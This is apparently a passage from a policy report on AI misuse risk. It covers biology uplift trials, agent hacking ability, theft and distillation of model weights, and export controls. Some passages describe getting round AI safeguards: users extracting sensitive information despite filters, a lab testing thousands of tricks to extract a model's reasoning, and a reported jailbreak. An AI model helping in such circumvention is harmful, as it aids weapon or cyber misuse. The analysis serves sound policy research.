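| Models | The best of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests | Mostly the best of mid-2025, with their safeguards |
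| Task | Five practical tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence | Eight sets of questions and problems related to biosecurity |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times the accuracy with AI |

In the written trial, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, and presumably people will get better at using them. The result rests on few people, since ten participants without a technical background answered most of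 the question sets. The plausible range for the gain is 2.6-fold to almost sevenfold.

Older written trials found smaller gains from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which fifteen teams gained nothing significant from AI, and a later trial that found gains of 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold with two of Anthropic's 2025 models. The tasks differed, so the results don't establish a trend, but they are what one would expect if better models help more.

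The laboratory trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI because so few participants succeeded. Only four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

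Some of the other measurements favour AI. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though that difference could be chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group succeeded. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a fourfold gain in lab work with those models, but weak evidence against a modest one.

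Several things explain the gap between the two trials. An exam question is already written in an expert's terms, but a novice whose cell culture is dying has to work out what to ask. A novice also can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and the AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things. Some skills are also hard to put into words, such as keeping a culture sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

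Neither trial represents a real attacker very well. Hong and colleagues made the job too easy in some respects. They gave their novices a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, both of which an attacker would have to find. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But the participants were paid volunteers who could study only during sessions, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, so a determined attacker might use the same models much better.

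People with some training may be the more worrying group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that someone with basic university biology could gain more than a complete novice, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed how much AI helped, but they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. Studies have still largely not tested people like the radicalised microbiology student in Zhang's taxonomy of attackers.

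Both trials also used closed models that are now old. Open models trail closed ones by months, so anyone with the hardware can now download a model that is at least comparable. Reflection AI compared Beam with twelve other open models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks in the written trial. All thirteen scored at least 43%, while a score of 33% is above the median for specialists answering questions in their own areas. These are exam results and don't address the problem of hands-on skill. But the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.6 applies to the models of mid-2025 and may not hold for later ones. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 releases because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

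### What a model could have done for Aum Shinrikyo

Biological terrorism may be rare because few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out this idea, which comes from the writer Holden Karnofsky, and the fear that AI could give the people who want to use such a weapon the skills to make it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test because it had both the knowledge and the intent. It had tens of millions of dollars, laboratories, companies through which it could buy supplies, and trained scientists who shared its aims, including a virologist and a chemist.

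Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to use chemical and biological weapons mostly failed. Its attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The anthrax it sprayed from a building in Tokyo in 1993 was a strain that vets use in vaccines. The nerve agent sarin worked better, and the cult's attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about twenty people and injured thousands. But the cult never got its plant for making sarin by the tonne to work properly. It made the sarin for the subway in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and the product was impure.

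*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that similar groups could do far more damage with AI, because a model could guide them through designing a pathogen, finding materials and spreading the result. Parts of this are plausible. A model could have told the cult that its anthrax was harmless, which might have saved it years of wasted effort or pushed it towards something worse. It could also have suggested why each batch failed. The cult's scientists worked in secret and couldn't show their problems to outside colleagues, so a model that nobody else could monitor would have been more useful to them than to an ordinary laboratory. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a similar warning from CNAS, a Washington think tank, that help with failed experiments could let non-state groups acquire biological agents sooner. The paper also stresses how uncertain such forecasts are, especially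 for biology.

A model could not have supplied a dangerous strain, though, and a group that learns it has the wrong culture still has to obtain the right one. In chemistry, the cult's main trouble came when it moved from making small amounts to factory production. Advice helps with that, but someone still has to build the equipment, find the leaks and avoid being poisoned. A model also could not have delivered the weapon or delayed the police. And a group that obeys a guru may ignore good advice, whether it comes from a scientist or a model.

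Aum's case is therefore some evidence for both sides. Money and trained staff were not enough, which suggests that a lone novice with a chatbot would be far from succeeding. But the cult got far enough for good troubleshooting to have mattered, and the added-risk formula gives the largest increase for groups of this kind. If there were many groups like Aum, open models with strong biology skills would be very dangerous, but so far there have been few.

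Materials may also become easier to obtain. Some companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, which stops customers who don't know how to avoid suspicion. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outscored the median expert on a benchmark that includes evading this screening. The benchmark ran on computers, and no one placed an order. Still, companies can no longer assume that unskilled customers will make the mistakes that screening catches.

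### Agents as a substitute for staff

A hacker does not need a laboratory, and an AI agent can do much of a hacker's work in addition to giving advice. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that it uses to work through a task in many steps. *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that agents can plan, break a task into parts and coordinate other agents. The article is mostly about extremist recruitment, but agents with these abilities could also replace members of a hacking team.

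In August 2025, AI agents were still poor at breaking into computer networks. OpenAI tested gpt-oss and o3 on five simulated networks that take a long chain of steps to break into, and neither model succeeded on any of them without hints. Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved its scores. Most of its failures came from mismanaging its time, misusing its tools and dropping promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking skill.

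Developers work to correct these faults because they affect every customer who uses an agent. An attacker who can't fix them can wait for the next open model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents reliably completed some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Leading agents now handle much longer tasks. AI companies had also found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in real cyber operations. Zhang, in the Tsinghua project, notes that Anthropic then withheld its Mythos model from the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Withholding this closed model gives defenders some months before an open one catches up.

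On RAND's scale, an OC2 operation has one person and a typical OC3 group has ten professionals. If agents do the searching, coding and testing, one person can do work that used to take a team, which moves them some way towards OC3 without hiring anyone. Agents don't supply everything else an OC3 group has, such as an insider's access or infrastructure from earlier attacks. But a developer who judged in 2025 that only organised groups could misuse a model may need to reassess that, even if individuals are no richer or cleverer than they were then.

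Agents can also make up for low skill by trying many times. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the company's professional-level set. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of a program on a private machine can fail that many times without alerting anyone. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably alert the defenders, so repeated attempts help most in the early stages of an attack, when defenders can't see them.

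All this takes computing power, and the argument of Tse and colleagues is much stronger here than it is for advice. A novice in a laboratory sends 23 prompts a day, but a team of agents may run around the clock, each producing far more text than a person could read. A gang with $1 million can rent the servers for that, but most teenagers can't. Attackers who use agents need fewer skilled people and more computing power, which suits those who have some money and few experts. The need for computing power also gives the owners of data centres a chance to notice them.

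AI may eventually make up for a lack of hands-on laboratory skill too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites demonstrations in which AI systems planned physical experiments and carried them out with automated equipment. Agents have also beaten the median expert at laboratory-automation tasks. For now, an attacker would need to own such equipment or deceive a company that does. If automated laboratories become common and don't check their customers, the gap between the results of the written trial and the laboratory trial could close quickly.

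### What terrorists do with AI, and what they might do next

People who study terrorism are often less alarmed than people who study AI. An article in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel argues that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. But Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the West African jihadist group Boko Haram has already made AI part of its combat and everyday operations.

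The historical argument is a good reason to expect most terrorists to use AI for ordinary things, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of a rare catastrophe. Open models are becoming cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, so preferring tools with those qualities no longer keeps terrorists away from AI. The absence of a past catastrophe also proves little about very rare events. Even if Greenblatt's estimate were correct, there would most likely be no bioterrorist pandemic in the next ten years.

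Writing down expectations beforehand can make the disagreement more useful. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Casper, Juelich and two co-authors published in October 2026, does this. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. This one examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It sketches two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. A year without an attack would not refute these predictions, because they only cover how one would unfold. If an attack does happen, investigators could check which mistakes came before it and whether the attackers used a model that anyone could download.

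## How states get comparable models without permission

If a developer doesn't publish a model's weights, a capable state can still steal them, train its own model on the closed model's answers (distillation), or build a comparable model from scratch. Theft affects whether a control can keep the weights from a state at all, and the other two routes affect how much keeping them from it would achieve.

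| | Stealing the weights | Distilling the model | Training independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Up to $10 million for a standard state operation, up to $1 billion for a top-priority one | Probably millions of dollars for the answers, plus the cost of training the copy | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model |
| Time | A year or more | Weeks or months to collect the answers | Months for one model, years to build up the staff and chips |
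| Chance of detection | Low for the best operations | High, but often after much of the copying is done | Little to detect, unless the state wants to keep the model secret |
| Result | The model itself, with safeguards the thief can remove | A model some months behind the original | Probably further behind, for a state with fewer chips |

The theft costs are the budget limits of RAND's attacker tiers, not observed prices. The last two columns are hard to separate in practice because Chinese developers both distil American models and do their own research.

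A state that only wants to use a model can also rent access under a false name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage. The group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. The group depended on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could disrupt the operation. A state that wants lasting, private use of a model needs the weights or a close substitute.

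### Stealing the weights

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched for real attacks on other systems. It ended up with 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about
- misusing existing credentials, such as a password that an employee gives away
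- undermining the access control system, for example through a deliberate back door
- bypassing that system, perhaps by finding a less secure copy of the weights
- AI-specific methods, which include distillation
- unusual access to data or networks, such as reading signals that leak from equipment
- physical access, from a planted device to a military takeover
- attacks through suppliers of software, equipment or services
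- human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or getting an agent hired

The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each attacker tier, based on how likely it was that a single operation could carry it out against an average technology company with only basic security. A method counted as successful if it helped the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps remained, so a high score does not mean the attacker would get them. RAND describes the final scores as a rough centre of expert opinion.

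Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. The score of 1 means they are probably infeasible for amateurs, criminal groups and insiders. A company that has prepared only for criminals and disgruntled employees may have no defence against them.

The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. Some thought Level 3 security, which RAND designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, would stop everyone. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Public evidence can't settle this, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. So the lack of a known state theft of a leading model is weak evidence that none has happened. States can also reuse what they've already paid for, such as a secret flaw in common software,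 so one more theft may cost them far less than the budgets in the table.

Measures that can stop a state from stealing weights get in the way of ordinary work. RAND's Level 3 calls for two independent layers of security, Level 4 for four and Level 5 for eight. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the servers holding the weights. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 18 days to copy a model the size of Kimi K3. Some experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate use. At Level 5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that Level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

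There is little sign that developers have reached that level since. Google DeepMind, for example, still recommends only Level 2+ for models with dangerous cyber skills. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers might already have the measures required at the lower levels. But protection against states could require isolated facilities and staff vetting to government standards, which might take years to prepare. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect security to remain uneven if companies regulate themselves. They think standards enforced by the US government would protect best against states but also burden the industry most.

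### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, the copier sends a large number of tasks to a "teacher" model, saves its answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it without seeing the teacher's weights, because the service that runs the teacher supplies the answers needed for training.

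Answers are most valuable when they include the teacher model's reasoning, because the student model can then learn the steps. Anthropic tries to prevent distillers from collecting Claude's reasoning. One laboratory tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick for extracting it, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A teacher can also grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude do this, and a developer can use such grades as the reward signal when training a model by trial and error.

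Anthropic has published these figures for 2026:

| Company accused | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |

The fourth row comes from a letter to US lawmakers described in Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). That row's period overlaps with the last row's, so the two may count some of the same exchanges. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total for the five campaigns in Anthropic's September report at nearly 200 million. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns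 targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Distillation on this scale is hard to hide. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But detection has not stopped it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another group.

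The accounts come from a grey market that also serves Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists. Uren describes intermediaries who supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Some save their customers' exchanges with American models and sell them to Chinese developers. A laboratory that buys these records does not have to contact the American company. Uren concludes that countermeasures would have limited effect unless they cut off most legitimate customers.

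The answers probably cost much less than the research they replace. If we assume an exchange costs ten cents at official prices, 151 million of them would cost about $15 million. Uren reports grey-market discounts of 70 to 90%, which would cut that to between $1.5 million and $4.5 million. Whoever copies the model still needs a capable model to train and the chips to train it on, so distillation is most useful to states that already have an AI industry.

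### How much distillation narrows the gap

NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make the strongest claim in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, describing distillation as the core of six companies' development strategy. The US agencies say that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

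The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, but it doesn't measure how much those answers improved their models. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3. R1 first came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5, so data from GPT-5 can only have helped later versions.

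DeepSeek's low reported costs are also a poor guide. The agencies call its well-known figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the figure covers only the final training run, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. They attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to better algorithms and say distillation was one of its techniques.

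Dario Amodei made a more limited claim in Anthropic's July statement, that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make it equal or superior. This is plausible, since a student model learns from a teacher model that already exists. A developer could still overtake the teacher by adding its own research. The claim also helps Anthropic's case for tighter chip controls, which look more effective if China's progress depends on copying.

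Kimi K3's results suggest that distillation copies some abilities better than others. The British and American government testing institutes found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains this. One reason might be that American developers block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves fewer good examples to copy. However, Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects. Both could be true if distillation transfers general reasoning well but specialist skill less well.

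A developer can prevent distillation by not offering the model to the public. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. A state that wants one of those models has to steal it or wait until its own developers catch up.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

In *Red Lines*, a study for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) counts seven Chinese developers with highly capable models. One of them, Zhipu (also called Z.AI), released a model in February 2026 that is compatible with Chinese-made Huawei chips and scored just behind two leading American models on popular coding tests. So China does not depend on stealing model weights to get comparable models.

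Estimates of China's lag behind the US in 2026 run from a couple of weeks to two years. At the short end, Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who says in a report on Kimi K3 that China has caught up. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts the model at least four months behind and probably six. The US government's testing centre tested DeepSeek V4 in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China was two years behind, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

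Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But developers choose which results to publish, and thezvi points out that Kimi K3 ran at maximum effort on all 35 benchmarks, typically using far more text than its American rivals use in similar tests. Thezvi expects it to do less well in practical work.

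The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Researchers usually define it as the time since an American model first reached the same score as the best Chinese model, so it drops when a stronger Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one. Comparisons of public models also leave out any that American companies haven't released, so the lag behind the best existing model may be longer than these comparisons show.

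Liang bases his two-year estimate on computing power, of which he says China has only 5% as much as the United States. A country can be far behind in chips but closer in models if it concentrates its chips on a few projects or learns from other people's models. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Zhipu, says the gap in both performance and computing power may not have narrowed at all. The British institute's figures suggest that the performance gap has narrowed, at least for open models, which trailed by six to ten months at the start of 2025 and by four to seven months in its later analysis.

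A reasonable summary is that Chinese models lag American ones by four to eight months in general ability, and probably by longer in the hardest cyber work. We can't infer from this lag how fast China would progress without distillation, because every recent Chinese model comes from an industry that has had access to American models.

### Know-how is harder to guard than weights

Spies can also steal the methods developers use to build models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how to protect "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They found 44 attack vectors. Six were new, including getting an employee to reveal something in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

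A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short, and workshop participants said that one as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party. They considered human intelligence gathering the greatest threat, and thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit some openings, such as careless former employees.

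A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but newer models will overtake the stolen one. Stolen know-how can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The two kinds of theft overlap because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

By a rough calculation, stealing a year's worth of know-how would save a state with few chips about five months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms make the same computing power three times as effective each year, while the computing power used to train leading models grows fivefold, for a combined fifteenfold gain. At that rate, a state with the leader's methods but a twentieth of its computing power, Liang's figure for China, would be about 13 months behind. If its methods were also a year out of date, it would be about 18 months behind.

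The calculation is crude, because the figure for algorithms comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023 and because a government could put an unusually large share of its chips into one model. Most estimates of China's actual lag are shorter than 13 months, as one would expect if its developers concentrate their chips and distil American models. Still, five months is about as long as many estimates of the whole lag, so guarding the weights while the methods leak would protect only part of a lead.

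### What guarding the weights buys

For a closed model that is already on sale, good weight security can delay China by perhaps four to eight months. It denies China that particular model, but Chinese developers will probably have a comparable one by the end of that period.

If a developer reaches Security Level 4, a state has to use one of its few OC5 operations to steal the model and give up another target. That could deter a state that expects to have a similar model by next year.

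A state without a strong AI industry might steal a model that it could not build. North Korea, for example, reportedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations, according to RAND, enough to pay for at least 40 operations at the upper limit of OC4. But it can also download a Chinese model some months later, so weight security again mainly delays access, as long as other developers keep publishing comparable weights.

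A delay of a few months may matter a great deal when progress is fast. Thezvi remarks that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, "but the months are denser now". At a fifteenfold gain each year, a six-month lead is equivalent to nearly four times as much computing power. If progress were twice as fast, it would be equivalent to fifteen times as much. A lead could also grow if the leader's models speed up the research that produces the next ones. A state that stole the weights at that point could use the model to speed up its own research, though with a twentieth of the chips it could run far fewer copies.

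Remler objects to measuring danger by the size of the lead. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. This is a good reason not to treat a lead as protection, but delay is still useful because defenders can use the time, at least to repair software.

The case for security that can withstand attacks by a state is therefore strongest for unreleased models, especially those that speed up AI research. Outsiders cannot distil these models, so theft is the only quick way to get them, and a few months' lead is worth the most with such models. The case is much weaker for a model that anyone can pay to query, or whose methods are already circulating among former employees.

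## Whether rules in democracies can stop those who do not comply

A locked server obstructs a thief who has no respect for the law. A law on who may publish, sell or use a model looks weaker, because it works only if people obey it. The usual objection goes like this:

1. Law-abiding people will obey a rule on model weights.
2. People who plan mass harm will not.
3. So the rule takes powerful models from harmless people and leaves dangerous people with theirs.

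The two premises are roughly true, but the conclusion follows only if dangerous people can also get the model without help from anyone who obeys the law. A gang willing to break any rule still can't download a file that no developer has published. The objection is therefore strong against rules that bind users, such as a ban on running certain models, but much weaker against those that bind the few companies able to make them.

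### Binding suppliers instead of attackers

Governments often control dangerous goods by regulating the sellers. A bomb-maker will ignore the law on explosives, but the companies that make detonators mostly obey it, so the bomb-maker has to steal detonators or improvise. The same approach could work for AI if there are few suppliers, the law reaches all of them, and attackers can't get an equal substitute abroad. Otherwise, an attacker can turn to a supplier the law doesn't bind.

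| What the rule restricts | Few suppliers? | All within reach of the law? | Equal substitute abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software in the 1990s | No, a single programmer could write it | No | Yes |
| Weights that developers publish | Only for the most capable models | No, many of the best come from China | Yes |
| Weights of the best American closed models | Yes | Yes | Not for some months |
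| The most advanced AI chips | Yes | Mostly, if allies help | Only in small numbers |

Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. Part of the reason is that physical goods are bulkier. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on one portable drive, and a smuggler has to succeed only once, because every later copy is free. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes tens of thousands of chips or more. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which a smuggler has to buy, ship and hide, and then repeat the process for the next generation of chips. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk from open models after release, but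 only at the right chokepoints.

### What a delay is worth

A control on closed weights usually buys time, because sooner or later another developer publishes something as good. A short formula gives the value of that time:

**Harm averted = added risk per year × years until an equivalent is freely available elsewhere**

In the earlier invented example, publishing a model added 0.75 successful attacks a year. If someone else publishes an equally capable model six months later, withholding the first one averts 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 attacks. Six months is realistic. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by a writer neutral about open models, puts the best open model about that far behind the closed frontier and predicts that the gap will last. With Epoch AI's average lag of four months, withholding the model averts 0.25 attacks.

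A six-month delay can matter a great deal if the yearly risk is large. Greenblatt's guess of 100,000 expected deaths a year would imply 50,000 fewer expected deaths from such a delay, though this estimate is as uncertain as the guess.

The formula leaves out what defenders do during the delay. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a scenario in which closed developers use their six months to warn the public and prepare. If preparation cut the added risk from 0.75 to 0.5 before the open model arrived, the delay would keep preventing attacks for as long as defenders remained better prepared than they would have been without it. But the formula also assumes that withholding the weights removes all the added risk during the delay. That overstates the benefit, because some attackers will jailbreak or steal the closed model.

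A control that only delays access to model weights can still be worth having, though people often dismiss it for that reason. Users lose the benefits of the weights only until an equivalent appears. If withholding weights for six months averts half as much harm as withholding them for a year, researchers and businesses also lose about half as much. Other burdens, such as setting up a licensing office or quarrelling with allies over who enforces what, don't shrink when the delay is shorter, so a control with large burdens of this kind needs a long delay to be worth having.

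### One developer can undo everyone's restraint

The delay ends when the least cautious capable developer publishes. Suppose twelve developers could each release a dangerous model, and each is 90% likely to hold back. If they decide independently, the chance that all twelve hold back is 0.9^12, or 28%, so the chance that at least one releases a model is 72%. With four developers, that chance is 34%.

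This can happen even if none of the twelve is reckless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the problem the unilateralist's curse. When well-meaning people each judge whether a step is safe, and any of them can take it alone, the most optimistic person determines whether it is taken. Real developers also watch one another, and each can justify publishing by assuming that a competitor will do so anyway. If enough of them reason this way, the assumption becomes true.

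Restraint is still worth pursuing for two reasons. First, very few developers can build frontier models, so restraining the newest and most dangerous abilities requires the fewest developers to agree. Second, nearly all of those developers are American or Chinese, so two governments could regulate most of them. A rule in only one country can still lengthen the delay, but by no more than the lag of the best developer outside that country.

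### CoCom and the Soviet Union

In 1949, the United States and its allies began a long trial of supplier controls when they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which came to include most NATO countries and Japan. Its members met regularly in Paris to agree on technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty.

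Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Perhaps the most important other cause of the lead, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, was that the Soviet economy was bad at developing civilian technology and at absorbing technology from abroad. China is good at both, so the same controls would probably delay it less.

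Some suppliers broke export laws even though their governments could punish them. In 1987, American analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machines used to make them. Both companies were based in countries that belonged to CoCom, the group that coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet bloc. Rules can therefore fail to stop suppliers as well as terrorists, although a large company has more to lose from being caught.

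CoCom's lists of restricted exports also grew. In the 1970s, American officials shifted their attention from products to the know-how behind them, which is much harder to separate into military and civilian. As the lists grew, the allies lost more trade and had more reason to overlook violations. CoCom disbanded in 1994, and its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each of its 42 members decide on its own exports. Its members include Russia but not China, so it is poorly suited to an agreement on AI.

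### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software resembles model weights more than a milling machine does, because anyone can send it across a border in seconds. In the early 1990s, the US government classed it as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether the rules covered Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials decided it was a defence article. Bernstein sued, arguing that the rules stopped him from freely publishing, teaching or discussing his own ideas.

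In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel (1997) ruled that the licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. The court had already held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. President Clinton had tried to avoid this result by declaring that the government controlled the software for what it did, not for the information in it. Patel rejected this argument, partly because the rules treated encryption software differently from other software.

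The controls were also failing in practice. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had been spreading over the internet since 1991, and programmers abroad could write their own. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000, before the appeals courts had settled the constitutional question.

One mathematician could write the encryption program Snuffle, but a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The encryption case is therefore a poor guide to whether governments can control who makes such models, though it is a much better guide to what happens once somebody has published one.

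### American rules on weights

The first American control on weights was largely consistent with that lesson. In January 2025, under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It cited the danger that such models would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The rule exempted published weights.

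The exemption also limited the control on closed models. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. This made some sense, since there is little point in guarding a model if attackers can download one like it, but it let any developer in the world loosen the American rule by publishing a larger model. The rule also covered some models trained abroad on American-controlled chips, unless the developer published the weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave other countries a reason to favour open models as a way to avoid the rule.

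Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration withdrew it two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline, Cheung and Wang report. The formal repeal did not come until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given no specific details in writing. The company understood that they were worried about a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models,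 including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

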